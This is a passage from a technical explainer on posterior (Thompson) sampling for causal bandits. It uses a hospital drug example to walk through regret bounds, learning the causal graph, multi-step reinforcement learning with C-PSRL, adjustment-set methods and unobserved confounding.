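The proof requires a binary reward. If the reward runs from 0 to M, the office can draw a 1 with probability reward/M, and a 0 otherwise, and learn from that draw instead. This preserves the ranking of the actions, and the bound on the original scale is M times as large.

### What the prior contributes

Elahi and colleagues calculated the entropy for the hospital's graph. Under flat rows, do() is best with a probability of about 0.08 and the other two actions with 0.46 each, which gives an entropy of 0.9165 instead of log 3. The coefficient of √T falls from 1.2837 to 1.1725, or by 8.7%. They give these figures for a different rule, information-directed sampling, but the same formula holds for posterior sampling. Passive records lower the entropy further:

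| Office's beliefs | Entropy | Coefficient of √T | Bound for the next 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three actions equally likely to be best | 1.099 | 1.28 | 40.6 |
| Flat prior on every row | 0.917 | 1.17 | 37.1 |
| After the hundred passive records | 0.586 | 0.94 | 29.6 |

Russo and Van Roy wrote that nearly all earlier bounds depended only on which models the agent considers possible, not on how likely it considers each one. Those bounds could not show how much historical data helps.

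The bound is loose when there are few patients. With flat priors on the table rows, an office that gave everyone the drug and ignored the results would lose about 0.14 recoveries per patient on average. The bound of 1.17√T on the total loss over T patients falls below that office's expected total only after about 70 patients.

The bound also covers only the average over the prior. The office could lose 460 recoveries per 1,000 patients in the 8% of models in which do() is best and still stay within the bound on average, provided it lost almost nothing in the other models. A prior that puts nearly all its probability on the wrong action has an entropy close to zero, so the bound is close to zero too, even though the hospital may do badly. Ordinary bandit problems have stronger guarantees. Russo and Van Roy cite a result by Agrawal and Goyal that, with binary rewards and a flat prior for each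 action, the regret of posterior sampling is at most of order √(K·T·log T) whatever the true probabilities are. The causal bound of Elahi and colleagues has no version that holds for all true probabilities.

The entropy can also overstate what the agent needs to learn. If the office were choosing among a thousand doses of the drug, finding the best one would take a lot of information, but neighbouring doses would have nearly the same recovery rate. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that when actions are related in this way, knowing roughly which one is best is enough for low regret.

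### Counting rows instead of actions

The factor K/2 does not account for shared rows, because the proof uses only the reward of the chosen action and not what the severity and treatment records reveal about the best action. If each round showed what every action would have earned, the same reasoning would give a ratio of at most 1/2 for any number of actions, and the hospital's coefficient would be 0.68 instead of 1.17. The hospital falls between these extremes, because each patient provides evidence about some of the other actions but not all. Elahi and colleagues leave bounds that reflect the amount of sharing to future work.

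*Regret Analysis of Causal Bandit Problems* (Lu, Tewari and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound of this kind under the stronger assumption that the agent knows in advance how often each combination of values of the reward's parents occurs under every action. The agent keeps a belief only about the reward rate of each combination, draws those rates from it, and uses them to compute each action's expected reward. If the reward has n parents with k values each, the bound on Bayesian regret is of order √(kⁿ · T), up to logarithmic factors, and the number of actions doesn't appear in it.

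The proof gives each reward rate an optimistic estimate: the observed average plus a margin that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations. An action's optimistic estimate is the average of the estimates for the combinations it leads to. Posterior sampling draws its action from the same distribution as the best action, so the two have the same optimistic estimate on average. The expected regret in each round is therefore at most about the margin of the chosen action. Over N observations of one combination, the margins add up to roughly 2√N. The total is largest when the observations are spread evenly over the kⁿ combinations, which gives a regret bound of order √(kⁿ · T).

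In the hospital example, the assumption means the office knows that 40% of cases are severe and that doctors treat 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones. Only the four recovery rates are unknown. The assumption would suit a hospital that has recorded severity and prescriptions for years and has just started to measure a new outcome. It doesn't improve the order of the bound here, because there are four combinations of severity and treatment and only three actions.

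The assumption matters when there are many actions. Ten binary variables that the agent can set give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 interventions, but if the reward has only two parents, there are only four combinations of their values. The information argument still applies. Once the agent knows how often each combination occurs under each action, an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of four unknown numbers with known weights. For such problems, Russo and Van Roy's bound replaces K with the number of unknown reward rates, here four, which limits regret over 1,000 rounds to at most 148. With K = 59,049, the bound would be about 18,000, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 1,000.

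| | Elahi and colleagues | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | The graph | The reward's parents, and how often each combination of their values occurs under every action |
| To be learned | Every row of every table | The reward rates |
| Recorded each round | Every variable | The reward and its parents |
| Regret grows with | √(actions × log(actions)) | √(combinations of parent values), up to logarithms |

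When the occurrence rates are known, the bound therefore depends on the number of combinations instead of the number of actions. But the rates must be accurate from the start, because the agent never corrects them. The bound of Elahi and colleagues does not require knowing the rates, although it weakens as the number of actions grows.

Part of the gap disappears if the agent first uses the graph to shorten the list of interventions. Lu and colleagues prove that an ordinary method can have regret of order √(3ᴺ · T) when only the first of N binary variables affects the reward. But the graph alone rules out every intervention except setting that variable to one of its two values, and an ordinary method restricted to those two actions would learn quickly. Shortening the list helps less when the agent cannot set the reward's parents directly.

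Mutti and colleagues found a similar improvement in reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the agent faces next. Their bound does not depend directly on the number of possible situations.

### Graphs that give no gain

Without further assumptions, the bound has to include the number of actions. Elahi and colleagues show this with a graph that has a single arrow from X to Y, where X has K values and the problem is an ordinary bandit with K arms.

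Suppose nine drugs have a recovery rate of 0.5 and a tenth has a rate of 0.6. Telling these rates apart takes on the order of 1/0.1² = 100 patients per drug, or 1,000 for all ten. A hospital with only 1,000 patients will therefore have treated most of them before it finds the better drug, losing an expected 0.1 recoveries for each patient given a worse one. The total loss is on the order of 100, which is √(10 × 1,000). In general, with K drugs and T patients, an advantage of about √(K/T) is just small enough to go undetected for most of the trial, so no method can guarantee regret below the order of √(K·T). The bound for posterior sampling exceeds this only by a constant and a factor of √(log K). The assumption of Lu and colleagues does not help here, because X is the reward's only parent and has K values.

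Lattimore and colleagues' problem has N binary factors that act on the reward, and it lies between no sharing and full sharing. Its difficulty, m, is the smallest whole number of at least 2 such that at most m factors take their rarer value with probability below 1/m. If 8 of 50 factors never vary without intervention and the rest take each value half the time, m is 8. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that Lattimore and colleagues also proved a lower bound on simple regret of the same order, √(m/T), up to logarithmic factors, so their method is close to the best possible. At m = N, the graph again gives no advantage.

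### Simulated tests

Elahi and colleagues tested posterior sampling on three simulated problems, with 500 trials of each. The learner had the graph and the list of actions but not the probability tables. The last column below gives the value of their bound for each problem.

| Task | Actions | Contexts | Rounds | Action–context pairs | Rows in the reward table | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
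| 1 | 3 | none | 2,000 | 3 | 4 | 57 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5,000 | 12 | 4 | 204 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 5,000 | 27 | 48 | 385 |

The first task uses the hospital's graph with different numbers. The published tables give rewards of 0.549 for do(X=1), 0.454 for do() and 0.408 for do(X=0). An agent choosing at random would have a regret of about 158 over the 2,000 rounds.

In the second task, the reward is high when X₂ matches Z, a variable the agent sees only afterwards, and low when they differ. An agent that sets X₂ has to guess Z, but if it sets X₁, an earlier cause of X₂, then X₂ can still respond to Z. As a result, the best action is different in each of the three contexts: do(X₂=1) in the first (reward 0.64), do(X₁=1) in the second (0.74), and do(X₁=0) in the third (0.70). An ordinary method needs a separate estimate for each of the 12 pairs of action and context, while the causal method can use every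 round to learn the same four reward rates.

Two of the three baselines ignored the causal model, except that they started from the list of actions the graph had already shortened, which makes the comparison fairer. One was ordinary posterior sampling, with a separate belief for each action in each context. The other was the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate. The third baseline, inspired by work of Lee and Bareinboim, combined each action's own record with an estimate from the causal model and gave more weight to whichever was less uncertain. Both estimates use the same patients' outcomes, so this baseline probably becomes too confident.

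Posterior sampling on the causal model had lower cumulative regret than the baselines, and information-directed sampling had the lowest. Each task used one set of probability tables for all 500 trials, so averaging over the trials reduces the effect of chance within one model but does not show how the methods compare on other tables. The trials also do not directly test the bound, which is on regret averaged over the prior.

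Lu and colleagues built a problem in which the reward has four binary parents, each with its own three-valued cause. The agent can set or leave alone each of those four causes but can't set anything else, so it has 4⁴ = 256 interventions, while the parents have only 16 combinations of values. Within a few hundred rounds, the causal methods had less than a third of the regret of ordinary UCB and posterior sampling, averaged over 20 runs. That early gap is partly due to the number of actions, since UCB has to try each one once, which takes 256 rounds here. Using the graph to shorten the list would still have left 81 actions.

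They then raised the number of values per cause from 2 to 6, which increased the number of interventions from 81 to 2,401. Over 5,000 rounds, the ordinary methods' regret kept growing, while the causal methods' regret stayed level. When they raised the number of parents from 2 to 6, the causal methods' regret again changed little, although their bound grows with the number of combinations. But only one parent affected the reward in that test, which made the problem easier than the worst case.

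Gonzalez-Soto and colleagues tested their causal agent on a choice between a pill and surgery and compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running value for each action and uses no causal model. Over 20 rounds, Q-learning did better, and the causal agent did no better than random choice until round 11. The causal agent was close behind Q-learning over 50 rounds, slightly ahead over 100 and about level over 200. With only two treatments, there was little evidence to share between actions. If the simulation always returned a treatment's most likely outcome, as the paper describes, one trial of each would have been enough to find the better one. The paper presents the test as a proof of concept. Its main result is that the agent earned about as much as Q-learning and also learned a causal model.

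### Closer to real data

In all of these tests, a computer generated the outcomes and the learner had the correct graph. Lu and colleagues also ran a test inspired by a technology company's email campaigns. The agent could set the product, the purpose of the email and the time of day, or leave any of them alone, which gave 80 interventions. Whether a recipient clicked a link depended on the length of the subject line, the template and the time of day, which together have 12 combinations. Both causal methods clearly beat the ordinary ones over 20 runs, but the clicks came from probability tables in the paper. Under those tables, the best intervention gets a click 62% of the time, compared with 49% when the agent sets nothing.

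*Causal Bandits with Propagating Inference* (2018) tested an algorithm that does not use posterior sampling. The paper simulated interventions on two published networks, Alarm, which models patient monitoring, and Water. On Alarm, with 793 or 3,796 interventions and at most 464 rounds, the algorithm's regret was more than 0.2 lower than that of a baseline that had too few rounds to try every intervention once.

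Rawat describes a field experiment in India in which Kasy and Sautmann used a variant of posterior sampling, without a causal graph, to compare six ways of recruiting farmers for an agricultural advice service. It had about 10,000 participants in 17 waves. Each method's share of the next wave was proportional to p(1−p), where p was the probability that it was best, so the leading method never got more than half of a wave. With the office's beliefs after the hundred records, that rule would assign 48% of patients to do(X=1), compared with 82% under posterior sampling. The researchers wanted to choose a good policy for use after the experiment, so they accepted more losses during it.

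## When the causal graph is uncertain

In the simulated tests, the learner started with the correct causal graph, which a real hospital may not have. Suppose the doctors agree that severity influences both treatment and recovery but disagree about whether the drug affects recovery, so some draw an arrow from drug to recovery and others leave it out. The office can treat this disagreement like its uncertainty about the tables, by giving each graph a prior probability and updating it as records arrive. Each update requires the probability of the records under each graph.

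### The probability of the records under a graph

Consider one row with prior counts a₁, …, a_K that add up to A. The first case has value k with probability a_k/A. Each case then raises one count and the total by one, so the probability of the next case has the same form with the new counts. Over N cases, of which N_k have value k, the denominators multiply to A(A+1)⋯(A+N−1), which is Γ(A+N)/Γ(A). The numerators for value k multiply to a_k(a_k+1)⋯(a_k+N_k−1), which is Γ(a_k+N_k)/Γ(a_k). Because the rows are independent, the probability of all the records under a graph G is a product over rows:

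P(records | G) = ∏ᵢ ∏ⱼ [Γ(Aᵢⱼ) / Γ(Aᵢⱼ+Nᵢⱼ)] · ∏ₖ [Γ(aᵢⱼₖ+Nᵢⱼₖ) / Γ(aᵢⱼₖ)]

The marginal likelihood of a graph is the probability of the records averaged over all the tables the graph could have. With flat priors, a row with s recoveries and f failures contributes a factor of s!·f!/(s+f+1)!. The untreated severe cases, with 2 recoveries and 6 failures, contribute 1/252. Cooper and Yoo show that the same formula holds for records that include interventions, if values are counted by their rule.

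Bayes' rule then turns the prior over graphs into a posterior:

P(G | records) = P(G) · P(records | G) / Σ_G′ P(G′) · P(records | G′)

In the hospital, severity and treatment have the same parents in both graphs. If the office also gives their rows the same priors, their factors cancel and only the recovery table matters. Heckerman and colleagues defend using the same priors on causal grounds: each variable responds to its parents through its own mechanism, and that mechanism does not depend on arrows elsewhere in the graph. For the hundred passive records, the comparison is:

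| Cases | Recoveries by treatment (graph with the arrow) | Recoveries overall (graph without it) | Probability with the arrow ÷ probability without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 34 of 48 untreated, 10 of 12 treated | 44 of 60 | 0.45 |
| Severe | 2 of 8 untreated, 16 of 32 treated | 18 of 40 | 0.93 |

The product is 0.42, so if the two graphs started out equally likely, the probability that the arrow exists falls to 0.30. The drug does work in this hospital, but the graph with the arrow has four unknown recovery rates instead of two and spreads its probability over more possible data sets. A hundred records do not show enough benefit to make up for that. With the thousand records from the first section, the ratio is about 37 to 1 in favour of the arrow.

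The prior over graphs matters while data are scarce. Many researchers make all graphs equally likely, although *Dirichlet Bayesian Network Scores and the Maximum Relative Entropy Principle* (2017) notes that other defaults may recover graphs with few arrows more accurately. Equal probabilities favour graphs with many arrows because there are more of them. Of the 25 possible graphs over three variables, 18 have two or three arrows. Heckerman and colleagues suggest starting from an expert's graph and multiplying a graph's prior probability by a constant κ, between 0 and 1, for every arrow that differs from the expert's. If the expert draws the drug arrow and κ is 0.1, the arrow starts with odds of 10 to 1, and its probability after the hundred records is 0.81.

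### Graphs that passive records cannot separate

Two causal graphs are equivalent if they imply exactly the same independences among the variables. Any passive distribution that fits one then also fits the other. For example, x → y → z and x ← y → z both imply only that x and z are independent given y. *A Theoretical Analysis of the BDeu Scores in Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2016) sorts the 25 graphs over three variables into 11 equivalence classes and puts all six graphs with an arrow between every pair into one class. The hospital's graph is one of those six, so passive records alone cannot show that the drug influences recovery rather than the reverse, which the office knows only because treatment comes first.

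Prior counts decide whether equivalent graphs get equal scores. If all the counts come from one set of imaginary records, the scores match. Heckerman and colleagues give an example with 12 imaginary records, in which a case with x and y both true has probability 6/12 × 3/6 = 1/4 when x causes y, and 5/12 × 3/5 = 1/4 when y causes x. Flat rows break the match slightly. For severity and treatment in the hundred records, the binomial terms in the two scores cancel, and the ratio in favour of severity → treatment is

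(45 × 57) / (41 × 61) = 1.03

These numbers are one more than the counts of treated, untreated, severe and mild patients. The ratio stays near 1.03 no matter how many passive records arrive. Heckerman and colleagues accept such a mismatch when the arrows represent causal relationships.

An intervention can distinguish between equivalent graphs. Ortega and Braun illustrate this with a device that has a green light, a red light, and a switch for each. Either green causes red or red causes green, and the two hypotheses are equally likely at first. Under both, the causing light is on half the time, and the other light matches it with probability 3/4.

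Someone who merely sees both lights on learns nothing, because the probability of this is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 under both hypotheses. Now suppose the person switches the green light on and the red light is on too. If green causes red, this had a probability of 3/4. If red causes green, the switch has no effect on the red light, which is on with probability 1/2. The probability that green causes red is now

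(3/4 × 1/2) / (3/4 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/5

If the red light had stayed off, the probability would have fallen to 1/3. One round is weak evidence, so it takes a little over 20 interventions of this kind to make the true hypothesis about 95% probable. Ortega and Braun ran posterior sampling on the device ten times under each hypothesis, drawing a hypothesis in every round and using its policy to decide which light to set. The agent identified the correct direction with high confidence.

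Their agent knew the probabilities 3/4 and 1/2 in advance. An agent with flat rows and no records would learn nothing from its first intervention about which light causes the other, because the red light would come on with probability 1/2 either way. It needs passive records for comparison. After 40 of them, with the lights matching in 30 and each light on in 20, the estimates are 0.73 and 0.5, and the same intervention raises the probability that green causes red to 0.59.

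The same comparison works in the hospital example. Suppose nobody knew whether severity came before treatment. If severity influences treatment, patients under do(X=1) are mild about 60% of the time. If treatment influences severity, they are mild about 28% of the time, the same rate as among treated patients in the records. Observing one mild patient under do(X=1) raises the probability that severity influences treatment from 0.51 to 0.68.

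### Drawing a graph, then its tables

When the graph is uncertain, posterior sampling first draws a graph from the current posterior over graphs, then draws the rows of that graph's tables. Together they form one complete model, and the agent takes the best action in it as before. After the round, the agent updates the counts under every graph, multiplies each graph's probability by the new record's probability under that graph before the update, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the next patient gets do(X=1), has a mild case and recovers. The probability of this recovery was 11/14 under the graph with the drug arrow and 45/62 under the graph without it, so the probability of the arrow rises from 0.30 to 0.31.

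In the graph without the arrow, all three actions have the same reward, so the outcome depends on how the office breaks ties. If it prefers the action that sets fewer variables, it chooses do() in about 74% of rounds, do(X=1) in 24% and do(X=0) in 2%. Under the true tables, that loses about 0.05 recoveries per patient, compared with 0.016 when the office knows the graph. It could instead break ties in favour of the action that is best under the other graph, which does not reduce the expected reward if the drawn graph is correct. It would then treat about 95% of patients but learn more slowly about untreated ones.

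Cooper and Yoo average predictions over all graphs, weighted by their probabilities. In the hospital example, this shrinks the drug's estimated effect from 0.13 to 0.04, which is sensible when the drug may do nothing. But as with tables, an agent that always acted on the average would not explore. An agent that used only the most probable graph would do worse here, because it would conclude that the drug does nothing and stop comparing the actions.

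### Too many graphs to list

The procedure stores a probability for every graph. There are 25 graphs on three variables, 543 on four, 29,281 on five and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten. Four shortcuts make larger problems manageable.

Knowing the order of the variables in time helps most. If every arrow must run forward in time and the prior treats each variable's parents separately, the posterior splits into one distribution over parent sets for each variable. Ten ordered variables have 2⁴⁵ possible graphs, or about 35 trillion, but the agent needs to score only 1,023 parent sets, because the first variable has one possible set, the second has two, and so on up to 512 for the tenth.

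Agents can also limit the number of parents per variable. If the order of the variables is unknown, they can compute exact probabilities for parent sets with an algorithm whose running time grows like p·3^p for p variables, or about 590,000 steps for ten variables and 70 billion for twenty.

When there are too many variables to compute the posterior over graphs exactly, researchers use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk over graphs. At each step, the program proposes adding, removing or reversing an arrow, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on the two graphs' scores. In the long run, the walk visits each graph in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step takes little computation, because changing an arrow affects the scores of only one or two variables. But the walk can stay among similar graphs for a long time, and an agent that stops it too early will draw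 from the wrong distribution.

### Treatment over several days

So far, each patient has required only one decision. But a doctor who treats a patient for a week chooses a drug each morning, and today's choice affects tomorrow's blood pressure. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy specifies the action to take in each state on each day.

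Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) keeps a Dirichlet distribution over the possible next states for each state and action. At the start of each episode, such as a new patient's stay, the agent draws a complete set of transition probabilities from these distributions. It computes the best policy for them by working backwards from the last day, follows that policy for the whole episode and updates the Dirichlet counts. Keeping one drawn model for the whole episode lets the agent carry out plans whose benefits appear only after several days, which it might abandon halfway if it drew a new model every morning.

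The number of rows soon becomes too large. One test by Mutti and colleagues has six binary state variables and three binary action variables. That makes 512 combinations, each with 64 possible next states, so the agent needs 32,768 counts. If each next-state variable depends on at most five of the nine current variables, six tables with at most 32 rows each are enough.

Mutti and colleagues' method, C-PSRL, is for a doctor who knows some of the causes but not all. The doctor lists the arrows they are sure of and limits how many parents each variable can have. For each of tomorrow's variables, the agent considers every parent set that includes the listed parents and stays within the limit. It starts with a uniform distribution over these sets, called the hyper-prior, and for each set it puts a flat Dirichlet prior on every row of the probability table.

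In each episode, the agent then draws a parent set for each variable, draws the probability-table rows that go with those parents, and follows the best policy for the resulting model. It can draw the parent sets independently because every arrow runs from today to tomorrow, so no combination can create a cycle. In the test, each variable has two known parents and at most five in total, which leaves 64 candidate sets. The agent therefore stores 384 weights instead of one for each of the 69 billion combinations.

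After a transition, the agent multiplies a parent set's weight by the probability that its row assigned to the observed value. The appendix gives this factor as (aᵢ+1)/(A+1), but integrating over the Dirichlet distribution gives aᵢ/A, which matches the marginal likelihood formula.

Mutti and colleagues prove that the Bayesian regret over K episodes is at most of the following order, up to logarithmic factors:

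(H^(5/2) · N^(1+Z/2) · d_Y + √(H · 2^(d_X−η))) · √K

H is the number of steps in an episode, N is the number of values each variable can take, and Z is the maximum number of parents a variable can have. There are d_X variables at the current step, including the action variables, and d_Y state variables at the next step. The degree of prior knowledge, η, is the smallest number of known parents that any next-step variable has.

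The first term bounds the regret from learning the tables when the agent knows the correct parents, and the second bounds the regret from finding those parents. The proof separates the two using the fact that, given the past, the drawn graph and policy have the same distribution as the true graph and the best policy. Knowing one more parent of every variable halves 2^(d_X−η), which is why Mutti and colleagues summarise the regret as of order √(K/2^η). But prior knowledge shrinks only the second term. With 100 steps, the first term in the test is about 6.8 million and the second about 113, so even perfect knowledge of the graph would hardly change the bound. The bound also far exceeds the test's largest possible regret of 50,000 over 500 episodes.

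The simulations are more informative about performance at this scale. Mutti and colleagues compared C-PSRL, given two known parents per variable, with PSRL, which used no graph, and with a version given the whole graph. Over 500 episodes on randomly generated problems, C-PSRL's regret was much lower than PSRL's and close to that of the version given the whole graph. Raising the number of known parents from one to four made little difference, which fits the small second term.

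Another test used a standard puzzle in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. On a 3 × 3 grid, C-PSRL and PSRL both eventually found a good policy. On a 5 × 5 grid, C-PSRL found one, but PSRL's regret was still growing at a constant rate after 400 episodes. Most of the benefit in these tests seems to come from using small tables, and much less from the doctor's exact list of arrows.

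C-PSRL may not find the true graph. Under additional assumptions, Mutti and colleagues show that a graph picked at random from those the agent drew will probably contain all the true arrows, but may also contain false ones. A missing arrow can make the best policy look wrong and so reduce reward, whereas an extra arrow only spreads the data over more rows.

### Averaging adjustment estimates

If each action sets one variable, the agent may need to know only that variable's parents, not the whole graph. If there are no hidden common causes, adjusting for those parents is enough to estimate the effect of setting the variable from passive records. *Bayesian Causal Bandits with Backdoor Adjustment Prior* (Huang and Zhou, 2023) uses this idea.

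For each action and each possible parent set, they use passive records to estimate the reward and its approximate standard error. They choose the Beta prior whose mean is the estimate and whose standard deviation is the standard error. The prior for an action is a mixture of these Beta distributions, weighted by the probability of each parent set. Results from the action update its Beta distributions, and every new record updates the probabilities of the parent sets.

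Suppose the hospital does not know whether severity influences treatment or the reverse, and considers the two equally likely. Adjusting the hundred records for severity gives estimates of 0.700 for treating everyone and 0.525 for treating nobody. Without adjustment, the estimates are 0.591 and 0.643. The averages are 0.645 and 0.584, so the drug looks better, but by much less than if the hospital knew that severity influences treatment.

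In the posterior sampling version of this method, the agent draws a reward for each action separately, so it may use one parent set for do(X=1) and another for do(X=0), which no single graph allows. In the hospital, the drug is better under one of the two graphs. Ignoring sampling error, an agent that drew one graph for both actions would treat half the patients, whereas with separate draws, treating has the higher reward in three of the four combinations of graphs.

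Huang and Zhou tested the method on 100 random networks with ten binary variables. The agent started with 100 to 3,200 passive records and could set any of nine variables to 0 or 1. Over 5,000 rounds, the method had lower regret than methods that ignored the graph, and more passive records helped. With 800 or more, it generally did better than methods that knew the reward's three parents and intervened only on them. This may be because, in their preliminary analysis, the regret bound no longer depends on the number of actions when there are many passive records relative to the number of rounds. The method took about 4.3 seconds per iteration, compared with less than 0.15 seconds for the others.

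Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *Causal Bandit over Unknown Graphs*, do not use a distribution over graphs. Their method assumes linear relationships and Gaussian noise rather than probability tables. For each action, it compares the average reward under the intervention with estimates from passive data that adjust for different sets of variables. It keeps the sets whose estimates agree with the experiments within the margin of error and picks one at random. It then combines that set's estimate with the experimental average and takes the action with the highest optimistic value.

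The method assumes that every invalid adjustment set gives an estimate that is wrong by some minimum amount, and small errors take many experiments to detect. In the hospital, treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.68, while the unadjusted records suggest 0.58. Telling these apart takes roughly 90 patients on do(X=1), even if the passive estimates are exact. With enough passive data, the leading term of Zhao and Zhou's regret bound does not grow with the number of actions. In simulations, the method had lower regret than ordinary confidence bounds and needed less computation than Huang and Zhou's method.

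De Kroon, Belgrave and Mooij (2020), in *Causal Bandits without prior knowledge using separating sets*, look for a set of variables such that, given their values, the reward does not depend on which action the agent took. Their agent applies posterior sampling with the same kinds of beliefs as the two-part method of Sachidananda and Brunskill, but it finds the variables itself with statistical tests of independence. If it finds several suitable sets, it uses the one with the least uncertain estimates. An error in the tests can bias the estimates, because the agent does not average over the sets it rejected.

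### Whether the agent needs to find the parents

Without hidden common causes, an agent that can set all of the reward's parents doesn't need to set anything else, so several earlier methods first identify the parents and then look for their best values. Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2026) prove in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* that identifying the parents can conflict with keeping regret low.

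In one example, a tablet always lowers blood pressure, which otherwise stays high, and every patient who takes it recovers. The tablet may act on recovery directly or only by lowering blood pressure. If a hospital gives everyone the tablet, all its patients recover, but it never learns which is true, because the tablet and low blood pressure always occur together. To find out, it would have to lower some patients' blood pressure without the tablet, and those patients would not recover if the tablet acts directly.

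The proof uses a larger version of this example, in which high-reward actions give no information about the parents, so an agent can identify them only by taking low-reward actions. If the agent tries all actions equally often, its probability of choosing the wrong parents shrinks like e^(−T), but its regret grows in proportion to T. More generally, an agent whose error probability shrinks like e^(−T^α) must have regret of at least order T^α in the worst case.

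Identifying the reward's parents can also be unnecessary. Suppose the agent can set ten binary variables at once, two of which are the reward's parents. A quarter of the 1,024 possible assignments give those parents their best values. For a run of 10,000 rounds, Shahverdikondori and colleagues' algorithm would pick about 18 assignments at random and run an ordinary bandit method on them. With 18 assignments, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is optimal. Up to logarithmic factors, this approach has the same worst-case regret as knowing the parents from the start. In simulations with one parent, practical versions of their algorithms had less than a twentieth of the regret of a method that first searched for the parent.

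The result counts against methods that must identify the graph before they earn rewards, which posterior sampling does not need to do. In the tablet example, it can give the tablet to everyone without ever learning how it works, provided it breaks ties in the tablet's favour. It explores only when a graph that is still plausible under the posterior has a different best action. Russo and Van Roy's bound reflects this, staying at or below 1.28√T for the hospital's three actions however many graphs the office considers. But C-PSRL's bound grows with the number of parent sets, including those that lead to the same policy.

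Beliefs about the graph may still be useful despite this result. Shahverdikondori and colleagues consider the worst case over all possible tables, and their agent starts without passive records. A sampler with a reasonable prior and a few hundred records may already assign low expected rewards to most actions. The paper also notes that its construction is deliberately extreme. If every variable can take each of its values with some minimum probability whatever its parents' values, the best action produces varied records, which provide evidence about the parents without the agent having to try worse actions.

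But low regret does not guarantee a correct graph. If the hospital ran out of tablets and wanted to know whether another way of lowering blood pressure would work, it could not find out from years of successful treatment. It would need to run experiments chosen to learn the graph.

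## When common causes are unobserved

Until now, every record has included the patient's severity. Suppose the hospital doesn't record it, so the office sees only the treatment X and the outcome Y. Severity still influences both, so it is a hidden common cause.

### Pooling passive and experimental records

An office that overlooks this would draw a graph with a single arrow from X to Y and, as usual, count passive and experimental records in the same rows. In the hundred passive records, 36 of 56 untreated patients and 26 of 44 treated ones recovered. With a Beta(1, 1) prior on each row, the estimated recovery probabilities are 37/58 = 0.638 for not treating and 27/46 = 0.587 for treating. The true values are 0.54 and 0.68, so the office ranks the two actions in the wrong order.

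If the office always took the action that looked better, it would withhold the drug. On average 54% of these patients would recover, so the estimated recovery rate without the drug would slowly fall. After n patients it would be about (37 + 0.54n)/(58 + n), which reaches 0.587 at n = 63. About nine fewer of those 63 patients would recover than if they had all been treated. Posterior sampling would do better because it would treat about 30% of patients from the start. At that rate the estimates with and without the drug would cross after about 40 patients.

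More passive data makes the problem worse. With the thousand records from the first section, the office would need about 826 untreated patients before the estimates crossed, and posterior sampling would at first choose treatment for only one patient in 40.

The error can also be permanent. In a graph with only X → Y, the reward of do() is a weighted average of the rewards of do(X=1) and do(X=0), so do() is never the best action in a drawn model. But in the version of the hospital where the drug harms mild cases, do() is the best action, with a reward of 0.58. The office would settle on do(X=0) and lose 0.04 recoveries per patient for as long as it kept that graph.

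### What passive records leave open

The truncated factorisation needs recovery rates for each severity, which these records cannot provide. In the long run, 44% of patients get the drug under their doctors' choices, and 25.6% get it and recover. Ordering the drug for everyone would change nothing for that 44%, but its effect on the other 56% is unobserved. The reward of do(X=1) would be 0.256 if none of the other 56% recovered and 0.816 if all of them did. By the same reasoning, the reward of do(X=0) could be anything from 0.36 to 0.80.

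In general, the reward of do(X=x) lies between P(x, y) and P(x, y) + 1 − P(x), where y stands for recovery. Bellot, Malek and Chiappa (2023), in *Transportability for Bandits with Data from Different Environments*, use this interval to describe what an agent knows before it experiments. The interval's width is the share of patients who got some other treatment, so passive records constrain the reward more tightly for treatments that doctors give more often.

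The two intervals give a range from −0.544 to 0.456 for the difference between treating and not treating. With two treatments, this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so passive records of X and Y alone can never show whether a drug helps. They also cannot rule out any action, because each action's interval contains the overall recovery rate.

Knowing that the hidden variable has only two values would not narrow the range, because a two-valued variable that matched the doctors' choices exactly could produce either extreme. A limit on the number of hidden values can be more useful when the outcome is numerical. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) models such an outcome as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one for each of finitely many hidden types of people, and shows conditions under which the effect can be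 computed. Recovery is a yes-or-no outcome, so its distribution has no shape that could reveal the types.

### Response types

The office can still write down a complete model without knowing what the hidden variable is. All that matters about a patient is which treatment the doctor would choose and how the patient would respond to each treatment. A patient may recover only with the drug (helped), only without it (hurt), either way, or not at all. These four response patterns, combined with the doctor's two possible choices, make eight types of patient, and the office puts a Dirichlet prior over the shares of the eight types.

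Each passive record fits two types:

| Passive record | Long-run share | Types it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Treated, recovered | 0.256 | helped, always recovers |
| Treated, did not recover | 0.184 | hurt, never recovers |
| Untreated, recovered | 0.360 | hurt, always recovers |
| Untreated, did not recover | 0.200 | helped, never recovers |

The eight shares sum to one, so seven are free. The four shares in the table also sum to one, so passive records fix only three of the seven numbers. These records don't change the prior's split of each pair between its two types, because both types produce the same record.

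Suppose the office gives each type a prior count of 1. After the hundred records, the mean rewards are 58/108 = 0.537 for do(X=1) and 62/108 = 0.574 for do(X=0). With unlimited passive records, the means would be 0.536 and 0.580, and the standard deviations would still be 0.12 and 0.09. Suppose instead that the office thinks drugs rarely stop people from recovering, and lowers the count for the two "hurt" types to 1/4. With the same unlimited records, the means become 0.644 for do(X=1) and 0.525 for do(X=0). The change in the prior reverses the ranking, and more passive records would not change it back.

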